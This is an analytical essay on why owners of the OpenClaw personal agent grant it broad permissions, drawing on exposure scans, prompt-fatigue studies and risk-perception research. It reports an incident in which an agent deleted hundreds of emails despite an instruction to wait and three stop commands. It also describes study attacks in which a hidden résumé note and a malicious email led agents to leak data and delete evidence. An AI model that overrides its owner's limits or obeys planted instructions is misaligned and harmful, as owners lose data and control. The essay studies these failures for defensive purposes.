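The only large-scale data on a setting in personal agents comes from internet scans. A scanner contacts public IP addresses and looks for signs of OpenClaw's control panel, such as its page title, icon or usual port number.

In early 2026, several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw instances. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans by the security firm Bitsight. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the scanning company Censys, gives an early count, and Pogorelec's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports two more Censys figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers the first results from SecurityScorecard, a security rating firm, and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*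 (2026) gives a later total. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys's search tool, and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) summarises an Axios story with the latest count.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys, via Pogorelec | Control panels | 2 |
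| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled with either of the two older names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, via Cruz | Every instance seen on the usual port in 13 daily scans | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, via Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard, via Constantinescu | Instances | Over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Instances that Censys's software recognised | 63,070 |
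| 7 April | Censys, via Pogorelec | Control panels | 85,478 |
| Published 13 October | Censys, via ClawBeat | Control panels | Over 54,000 |

Figures from Censys data rise from January to April, and only the October number suggests a fall. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about half between February and the end of March, and credits the security warnings, but it compares one company's total with another's. *ASTELD* repeats an estimate of 500,000 for late March, which is about eight times what CyberDesserts found at the same time, and no other count is close.

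The early growth mostly reflects how many new users were installing OpenClaw. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard observes that scans for a security flaw usually find the most machines at the start, and fewer as owners fix them. With OpenClaw, the number kept rising.

Censys found that most of the OpenClaw control panels it reached in January still required a token for access, a long password that the program generates. Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, so the counts can't show what proportion of owners made their gateway reachable.

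### Whether the defaults exposed them

SecurityScorecard blamed the defaults, saying that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box", according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). The Reddit user who warned that the gateway ships open also blamed the defaults.

The February code review confirmed that this is true of containers but not of ordinary installations, although OpenClaw's security policy allows their owners to open the gateway themselves. On a laptop behind a home router, the container setting usually exposes the control panel only to the household, but on a rented server with a public address it can expose the panel to anyone on the internet.

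Owners of ordinary OpenClaw installations had to choose settings that exposed their agents to the network. Cruz describes how an owner who wants to reach the agent from anywhere picks the network option when setup asks where the gateway should listen. The control panel then does not work over an unencrypted connection from another machine, but its error message names the setting that turns this check off. OpenClaw next asks for a password or token, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a".

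Some owners instead installed a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it to the gateway. These connections appear to come from OpenClaw's own machine, which can leave the agent open with no password. Both groups had overridden a safe default, and often then a second one.

Cruz presents this as Bitsight's understanding of the causes and doesn't say how many owners took each route. No scan separates containers from ordinary installations either. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 78% of the exposed panels still carried the older names Clawdbot or Moltbot. Those versions could run with authentication switched off, and reviewing later code can't establish how each of them behaved when first installed. Defaults probably account for many exposed containers but are a poor explanation for the other exposed installations.

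The old names are better evidence of general inertia. The project became OpenClaw on 30 January, and ten days later fewer than a quarter of exposed panels showed the new name. Not all of the others were neglected, since Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations still growing after the change. But slow updating is common. Pogorelec reports that owners of exposed Jenkins servers, which programmers use to build and test code, upgraded at a rate of 5% to 9% a month. Owners of Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded at about 2% a month until a ransomware gang claimed attacks on it. After that, 63% of the servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. These are business systems with professional administrators. If hobbyists update no faster, a safer default in a new release will take a long time to reach existing users.

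### Setups that somebody else chose

Many owners start from settings that neither they nor OpenClaw's developers picked. Cruz thinks rented cloud servers were the most common way of putting OpenClaw online, and notes that influencers recommended them even while warning that the agent had no guardrails. A person who follows an influencer's video step by step ends up with the influencer's settings. OpenClaw's documentation for *v2026.10.1* (2026) links to instructions for more than a dozen hosting services, including DigitalOcean, Hostinger and Railway.

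Copying can make an agent safer too. The project publishes complete configurations that owners can paste in to keep the gateway local, require pairing and restrict the tools. An owner who finds one of these before a permissive file on a forum gets a much more restricted agent for the same effort.

China has the clearest signs of large-scale installation. About half of the gateways CyberDesserts counted were on three Chinese companies' servers, with 14,000 at Tencent, roughly 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. CyberDesserts also cites press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen. For people who had OpenClaw installed at such an event, or paid someone to install it, the default is whatever settings the installer left in place.

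SecurityScorecard took the concentration of OpenClaw gateways at large hosting companies as a sign that people were reusing insecure setups. That may be right, since one insecure template can produce thousands of identical gateways. But rented servers have public addresses and most home computers do not, so a scan would find OpenClaw mainly at hosting companies even if every owner had configured it individually. Nobody has published a check of the default settings in the installers or the hosting companies' ready-made versions.

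Borrowed setups extend the default view more than they contradict it, because owners still keep the settings they were given. But OpenClaw's developers have less influence over these setups than their position suggests, because changing the installer doesn't affect a server that someone built from an old template. Non-programmers are probably affected most, since they have the most reason to have someone else install the agent and are least able to check the installation afterwards.

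### When a safe default gets in the way

The main objection to the view that defaults decide is that people do change a setting when it stops them from doing what they came to do. The March reversal appears to support this. The safe default lasted less than a week, as it gave owners an agent that only talked when they wanted it to act.

Anyone affected could have restored the tools by changing one setting to "coding", but the owners in the two bug reports described the missing tools as a fault. They strongly disliked the default, yet it still determined what their agents could do because they didn't know they could change it. CoClaw suggests that experienced users changed the setting and carried on, while some newcomers decided that the product looked impressive but did little. That is a guess, but people who gave up would not have filed bug reports, and they too would have kept the default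 until they quit.

The reversal also shows that users influence defaults. The developers went back to the "coding" profile because people wanted file and command tools. If most owners now have that profile, they may have it because it was the default or because they would have chosen it anyway, and it is impossible to determine which from a count of profiles.

Claude Code's approval prompts, which were on by default in June 2026, are a better test because people find them irritating but can work with them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had taken some step to see fewer of them. Some of the other 38% may have used the tool too little to be bothered, and programmers can find a setting more easily than the average OpenClaw owner. Even so, most users moved away from the default once the prompts kept interrupting them.

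Strict and permissive defaults therefore seem likely to last for different lengths of time. Owners notice a missing file tool on the first task that needs it. A gateway that accepts only local connections may never bother an owner who sends instructions through Telegram, so that strict default can last. Running commands without approval causes no inconvenience until a command does damage, so the owner has no reason to look for the setting before then. The view that defaults decide is most convincing for this setting, which is also the one with which OpenClaw grants the most power. The view is much weaker for approval prompts, which give people a new reason to change the default every time they appear.

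## The view that repeated prompts wear users out

Users who get too many approval prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. The term "permission fatigue" covers both, although turning prompts off is a decision and people can stop reading them without noticing. If fatigue explains how people handle their agents, the same person should judge a command more carefully in the first prompt of the day than in the fiftieth, and people who get fewer prompts should answer them better.

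### How habituation works

The proposed mechanism is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal as they see it repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard account. The brain forms a model of a signal at first sight and automatically compares later signals with it. If a new warning resembles the model, the person pays it less attention and relies on memory instead. Habituation is learning rather than tiredness, so a well-rested person can still overlook a familiar prompt. People also forget some of what they learned, so attention should partly recover after a break.

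*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people through a working week. Each day the volunteers spent about half an hour in a brain scanner, looking at 260 images of security warnings and ordinary software and rating how severe each warning was. Some of the software images were new every day, which let the researchers distinguish habituation from a general loss of concentration. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as images repeated. People's eyes settled on each image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and about 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

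Participants in the scanner risked nothing, so the researchers ran a second experiment on students' own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They could always pick a different app. They saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day.

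Among students whose warning always looked the same, the refusal rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 55%. In a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, it fell only to 76%. Students were randomly assigned to the groups, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that a familiar appearance made people less careful. Part of the first group's drop may have been sensible learning, since no app had harmed anyone, but that was equally true of the second group. In a survey afterwards, the students still rated the risky permissions as far more worrying than the safe ones, so they had not forgotten which were dangerous.

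The odds of a refusal roughly doubled when a risky warning followed a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise.

Vance and colleagues also summarise two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others that more closely resemble an agent's approval prompts. In the first, from 2013, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

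These experiments mostly involved students and people doing small paid tasks online. This kind of habituation requires no expertise, so there is little reason to expect hobbyists or non-programmers to avoid it.

### Permission requests on phones and computers

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined how people responded to permission requests on their phones. At the time, Android showed all the permissions an app requested on one screen before installation, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 25 people in the laboratory, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed, and 20% could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because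 of permissions.

Fatigue would produce figures like these, but so would other causes. Felt and colleagues measured attention at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether it had declined. Someone unaware of the list may have stopped noticing installation screens years earlier, or may never have looked at one closely.

In 2007, Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asked for confirmation whenever a program needed administrator rights. In October 2008 Microsoft reported that people had approved 89% of these prompts in the original version and 91% after the first major update, and worried that they were answering out of habit. But the approval rate did not fall even though the update had reduced the share of sessions with a prompt from about half to a third. Most people had presumably just started the program that needed the rights, so approving was the correct answer.

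Chrome users, by contrast, granted few of the requests in which a website asks to send them notifications, though these were the most common kind. Igor Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that such requests made up 74% of all Chrome's permission prompts, and that users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. Frequent prompts evidently do not always lead people to approve them.

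The difference probably arises because someone who refuses a notification request can carry on reading the page, whereas someone who refuses an agent's command may have to find another way to finish the job. Habituation explains why people stop reading the prompts, and they probably press whichever button gets them back to their task fastest.

Phones and browsers now limit how often they ask. Since 2015, Android apps have requested most sensitive permissions when they first need them, and newer versions of Android stop showing a request that the user has refused twice. An iPhone app normally gets one chance to ask for the camera or contacts, after which the user can change the answer only in the settings. Browsers ask separately for each website and usually remember the answer. Requests from agents are harder to limit in this way. One answer can cover a phone app's later use of the camera,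 but an agent may write a new command at every step, and an earlier answer may not cover it.

### Warnings that people heeded

The best evidence against a simple fatigue explanation comes from browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used telemetry from Chrome and Firefox to record how people responded to about 25.4 million real warnings of three types. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm that a site is genuine. The table shows how often people clicked through each type of warning to the site.

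| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A majority heeded five of the six warnings. The Firefox certificate figure came from people who had chosen to run a test version, and all the data came from users who had agreed to share it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that such users care less about warnings than most people do. If so, the public as a whole was more careful than the table suggests.

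Part of the large gap between the two certificate figures comes from how often each browser showed the warning. Firefox saved a user's acceptance of a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. If a person turns back from one site and clicks through to another nine times, the clickthrough rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, which removed cases where people would probably have turned back. The repeated warnings may also have worn Chrome users out, but the rates alone are not enough to establish that.

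Akhawe and Felt found better evidence of fatigue within Chrome. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of warnings, and people clicked through those 57% of the time, half of them within 2.7 seconds. The researchers interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. Alternatively, they suggest, an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked normally before, whereas a site with the more common error may have shown the warning on every visit.

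People seem to consider what they know about a site when they respond to a warning about it. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that their response depended on their history with the site. They consistently heeded warnings about sites they hadn't visited before. Users who were worn out and had stopped reading the warnings would have no reason to treat new sites differently.

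The malware and phishing warnings were much rarer than an agent's approval prompts, and they were almost always right. A Chrome installation that showed any malware warnings showed about three over five weeks. A Claude Code user may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, according to Anthropic, and most concern safe, routine commands. The browser data gives good reason to think that people heed rare, reliable warnings, but it does not cover anything as frequent as an agent's prompts.

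### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and used the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people "stop paying close attention". By August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic suggested that such a high rate meant many users were clicking by reflex, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

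A high approval rate is weak evidence that users have stopped paying attention unless one knows how many prompts deserved a refusal. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive person who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which was meant to improve on users' decisions, had a higher approval rate than they did. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees, it allowed 99.6%.

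The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful between March and August, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

### A planted command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in an approval prompt. It recruited 1,053 professional software testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything harmful.

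Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that it had allowed. By subtraction, both refused 137 commands and both allowed the other 110.

The result most directly relevant to fatigue is that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely higher than the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, which is about 3%.

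That is a steep decline, but it accounts for few of the approvals. If the testers had refused at the early rate throughout, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it. The decline within a session therefore cannot be the main reason people missed the danger. They may have arrived already habituated, since many had presumably answered similar prompts in their daily work and a night's rest restores only some attention. They may also have read the command and failed to see what was wrong with it. Anthropic has not reported how people responded when the dangerous command was the first prompt, which would help distinguish these two explanations.

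The decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through 50 prompts sooner, so the later group could have contained more careless people from the start.

More generally, people may not behave in a test as they do at home. The testers were not risking their own code, files or passwords, and a paid worker may assume that a test environment is disposable. Akhawe and Felt discuss this problem in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own bank details did.

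The same problem probably inflated Anthropic's result, though by how much is hard to estimate. Laboratory participants clicked through an earlier version of Firefox's certificate warning 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the later version in real use. A gap that large in Anthropic's experiment would mean that people working on their own machines stop about half of dangerous commands, or somewhat more. The comparison is crude because Firefox had also reworded the warning, but it suggests that 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people protect their own files, even if the testers did become less attentive as the prompts went on.

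The experiment comes from the same announcement as Anthropic's settings figures, so the same caution about the company's motives applies. The announcement does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot check how obvious the danger was. In March the company had been more guarded, conceding that the reviewer might be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment also had no group that received fewer prompts, so it cannot show that asking less often would have made the testers more careful.

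### People who got only 18 prompts

A smaller experiment produced a much higher refusal rate among people who don't work in software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the person had asked for, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that they were travelling. Participants who had to approve every action refused an average of 59.6% of these seven. They still allowed 94% of the actions that the day's tasks required.

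The experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute the contrast with 13.6% to the shorter session. Yan described each action in plain language, so nobody had to interpret a command. More than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal, which gave people good reason to keep reading. The overreaching actions were also milder than a clearly dangerous command, and most concerned familiar things like money and messages. The participants, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own at stake.

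Yan also varied the number of prompts. For a second group, an automatic reviewer handled eight harmless actions and left participants to decide the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that got all 18 prompts. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people answered more carefully when they got fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to wear anyone out, so the result is compatible with the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. But it doesn't support the idea that cutting a few prompts from a short session will improve judgement.

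### What programmers say about their own attention

Programmers who use agents describe something close to habituation. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another found reading every request exhausting. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

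Salerno and colleagues point out that those shares are probably too low, because people may not notice or admit that they have become careless. Still, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers suggest that people skim routine prompts and save their attention for the ones that look risky. If they do this successfully, a high overall approval rate is harmless. Anthropic's testers mostly failed at this, though the laboratory setting may partly explain why, and a survey cannot show whether the practitioners would do better.

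Some of the carelessness that interviewees described had little to do with how many prompts they had seen. One approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another stopped reviewing the agent's work almost entirely under a deadline of a few hours. Both might have been just as careless with the first prompt of the day, and an agent that prompted less often would not have given them more time.

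Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* argues that users in the accidents it collected accepted the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster.

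People who turn the prompts off may be worn out, or they may have decided that the prompts aren't worth the time. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because annoyance is also a reason to decide that the prompts aren't worth answering. Habituation better explains why people who leave the prompts on approve a command they would have refused had they read it. It is a weaker explanation for someone who knows what bypass mode does and chooses it.

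### How much of this reaches a personal agent's owner

Non-programmers meet frequent prompts in some agents. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in late May and early June, and four relied at least partly on prompting the user, often many times. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. They cite fatigue as a risk of this design but did not measure it. Some of these prompts are already disappearing. In October Anthropic said automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps, not only in Claude Code.

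OpenClaw is different because an ordinary installation runs commands without asking. Owners who never changed this setting, "full", have had no OpenClaw approval prompts to tire of, so fatigue is a poor explanation for why they use the most permissive option. It could explain why an owner who turned on "ask" mode later gave it up. The Reddit users who complained about repeated requests show that this irritation exists, but there is no count of how many went back to "full".

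An owner may also bring a habit of ignoring warnings to a new agent. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Krol and others in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. More than half of them later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. If they are right about why they ignored it, an owner who turns on "ask" mode after years of cookie banners and security pop-ups may pay little attention even to the agent's first prompt.

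## The view that users misjudge the risk

On this view, people grant agents broad permissions because they don't understand what those permissions allow or how they could be harmed as a result. Even an owner who reads every approval prompt carefully can give an agent too much power if they don't know what the request makes possible. If this is right, owners would probably tighten their settings once they understood the risks.

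Owners who connect an agent to a mailbox can end up with the same permissive settings for different reasons. One may not know that a stranger's email can contain instructions the agent will follow. Another knows this but wrongly feels safe because nobody else can message the agent. A third knows that a sandbox would help but can't set one up. A plain warning might help the first owner but not the third.

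*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, a guide from June 2026, describes much the same barriers. It argues that jargon keeps people from understanding the threats, that the documentation doesn't tell them what to do, and that they lack the computer skills to do it. The introduction asserts these barriers without measuring them. Its main support is a 1999 study by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, in which only a third of 12 people correctly signed and encrypted an email within 90 minutes. A trial with ten people, reported in the guide, gives some evidence about the barriers, but it was meant to evaluate a security tool the researchers had built.

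### Knowing that the danger exists

Most people who use AI seem to know it carries some risk. None of the ten people in the guide's trial had ever worked with computers professionally, yet they rated their awareness of the risks at 3.8 out of 5 before the trial began.

Users may know much less about particular dangers. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users in Britain and found that most regular users didn't know that companies could train models on their conversations, or that they could opt out. *PrivWeb* (2025) interviewed people about agents that operate a web browser for them. They worried that such an agent might collect their names and other personal details, but they weren't sure what data it collected, and some had not looked at the privacy policies.

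*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent is working against them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each completed three tasks using an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked the candidates. In another, a malicious email led the agent to send out private information and delete the evidence.

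Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident they could spot problems with AI. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had received only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Just 2.7% of participants correctly described what had happened.

About 89% of the participants had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. Li and colleagues report that professionals with coding expertise noticed attacks even less often than the other participants (6.8% against 9.6%) and call this an "expert's paradox". With 69 professionals and 114 others, the difference amounts to a few people and could easily be chance, but the results give no evidence that expertise protected anyone.

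The experiment measured whether people noticed an attack, not how they choose permissions. Several of the attacks left little to notice, so a person could understand the risks and still miss them. Li and colleagues also conclude that people recognise when a task is risky but do not act more safely. Participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, they gave those ratings after the tasks, so the ratings cannot show what they were thinking while the agent worked.

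### Connecting a danger to a setting

Research on phones gives clearer evidence that people misunderstand permissions. In the 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, only 3% of the people surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what Android permissions allowed. In the laboratory, where the researchers could ask follow-up questions, 24% of participants showed a competent understanding.

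People also struggle to understand permissions when a phone asks for them one at a time. Shen, Wei and colleagues, in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, found that these requests gave very little information about what a permission covers and what could go wrong. In their surveys, about 6% of users could accurately infer the scope of a group of permissions from what the phone displayed.

*Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reviews earlier research which found that people mostly grant a permission if it fits what the app does and what they expect of it. This shortcut works reasonably well for a torch app that requests access to the phone's contacts, since a torch has no use for them. It works badly for a personal agent, which is meant to do whatever its owner asks, so almost any permission seems to fit.

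Some of OpenClaw's settings can also mislead people who reason sensibly from their names. An owner might remove the `write` and `edit` tools and conclude that the agent can now only read files. But if `exec` is still available, the agent can run a command that overwrites or deletes them. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that tool policy blocks tools by name, regardless of their effects, which the sandbox is meant to limit. That explanation only helps people who know what a shell command can do. Programmers make similar mistakes, as the many who permanently allowed `find` probably did.

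Even people who write safety advice can get a setting wrong or miss a change to it. According to the guide for non-technical users, OpenClaw has run commands in a sandbox by default since two releases in the spring of 2026, provided the necessary software is installed. But OpenClaw describes sandboxing as opt-in. The behaviour may have changed after the guide's researchers checked it. Either way, a beginner who relies on the guide could believe that a sandbox protects their files when there isn't one.

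### Carrying out the fix

The guide's trial is most informative about people who know that something needs fixing. The ten volunteers had no programming experience, and few had used an agent like OpenClaw. They tried Aegis4All, a skill that scans an OpenClaw installation for risky settings, adds safety rules and explains how to fix the problems it finds. Their confidence in configuring the agent was the lowest of the eight things they rated beforehand, at 2.4 out of 5, and rose only to 2.9 afterwards.

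All ten volunteers ran the scan by themselves. Six completed the repairs and four did some of them. Six of the seven who said they basically understood the instructions finished, and none of the three who found them confusing did. A split this lopsided would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. But the volunteers described their understanding after the task, and those who had failed to finish may have been more inclined to call the instructions confusing.

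The average scan score rose from about 68 to 83 out of 100, so beginners can fix a good deal when a tool identifies the problems. The trial had no group working without the tool, so we don't know how many would have fixed the problems without it.

Aegis4All also could not make some repairs. On the researchers' Windows test machine, OpenClaw ran with administrator rights, which let it change almost anything. Aegis4All did not move it to a limited account, because that would have shut down the gateway the skill depended on, so the owner has to do this by hand. OpenClaw has its own security audit, which can repair some settings automatically, but the owner has to start it by typing a command in a terminal, and the people who most need the audit are the least likely to be comfortable doing that.

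### Why the risk feels small

Someone can fully understand a permission and still underestimate the chance of harm. Psychologists have documented several reasons for this, though mostly in studies unrelated to software.

People tend to think that misfortune is more likely to happen to others. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves less likely to experience the bad events and more likely to experience the good ones. A user who reads that an agent deleted someone's inbox may similarly assume that the victim was careless.

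Bad experiences with AI may not stop users from feeling safer than other people. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 193 participants had seen AI systems fail before. They trusted AI less than the others did (3.65 against 4.30 out of 5) and said they checked its work more often, but they were almost as confident that they could spot problems (3.96 against 4.11). The researchers did not ask whether participants felt safer than other people, which isn't quite the same as feeling able to catch a problem.

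Liking something also makes it seem safer. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. A personal agent provides benefits every day, and it also talks to its user. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's warmth and confidence can encourage people to delegate to it, although neither is evidence of competence. If so, the Reddit users who were delighted with their agents may have given them more access partly because of that delight.

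Early success is a more rational reason to trust an agent. Handling 200 tasks without trouble is some evidence that an agent is reliable, but not much evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an agent does serious damage once in every thousand tasks. Its owner has an 82% chance of seeing no serious damage in the first 200 tasks, but at ten tasks a day, the chance of seeing some within a year is about 97%. Owners learn about their agents almost entirely by trying them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble this way give rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, partly because a short run of tries often contains no rare outcome.

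Jin and colleagues have no data from users, but they expect people to supervise OpenClaw less as they get used to relying on it. One well-documented case shows how this can happen.

### An instruction mistaken for a limit

Summer Yue is a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, according to Fortune (2026), so she knew far more about how AI systems go wrong than most OpenClaw owners do. She had used the agent on a test inbox for weeks. It did well and she came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox.

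In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting. Her screenshots show it using `exec` to run a mail program and proposing to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. From her phone, she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, all within about three minutes. It kept going, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

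Yue blamed compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, unlike the test inbox, and Yue concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

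That explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the messages telling the agent to stop, because those were new. They may have been queued until the agent finished what it was doing.

Losing one sentence could do this much damage because the instruction to wait existed only as text in the conversation. The model rereads the conversation each time it decides what to do next, and the instruction is one of many things in it. The gateway doesn't check the model's requests against what the owner said in the chat, so the instruction works only while it remains in the text the model reads and the model gives it enough weight. A summary can drop it, the model can misread it, and a planted line in an email can contradict it.

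The gateway enforces its settings even when the model has misunderstood the task or forgotten what the owner said. Yue's posts don't show her settings, but OpenClaw's default, bypass mode, would produce the behavior in the screenshots. "Ask" mode would have interrupted the first deletion unless an allow rule already covered that command. Giving the agent a read-only login to her mail would have been better still, because her mail provider would then have refused every deletion.

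OpenClaw has since made this kind of accident less likely by keeping a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions and, in new installations, checking the quality of each summary. According to its documentation, older details and pending requests can still drop out when they don't fit, so an owner could still lose a restriction typed last week. In *Making OpenClaw remember what it's doing after compaction*, Wu describes a problem similar to Yue's. When Wu ran the agent in a dozen chat channels, it often lost track of "key guidance and restrictions" as conversations grew long.

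The number of owners who confuse an instruction with a limit is unknown. Ma and colleagues conclude from their Reddit posts that users understood OpenClaw's permissions as a set of instructions, but their example is one user, who described the configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". That user may have understood the problem very well. The user who required a person's approval for every outreach email could have enforced that rule through a setting or only written it in the agent's instructions. The excerpt doesn't show which, and the two offer very different protection.

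The guide for non-technical users partly repeats the confusion. To prevent unwanted deletions, Aegis4All adds a rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before risky actions. The rule is part of 146 lines of text that the skill writes into files the agent reads at the start of every session, so it is much harder to lose than a sentence in a chat. But the guide claims that the rules guarantee a lasting defence, and they cannot, because the model can still misread or ignore them. An owner who installs the skill but leaves command approval off is still relying on an instruction, as Yue did, though a more durable one.

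### People who know and go ahead

Many owners can name the dangers accurately and run the agent anyway. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues counted 14 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical, and listed four protections that every owner should add. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a researcher recounts seeing people call the agent dangerous, trying it out of curiosity, and putting it on a separate small computer to keep it off a work laptop.

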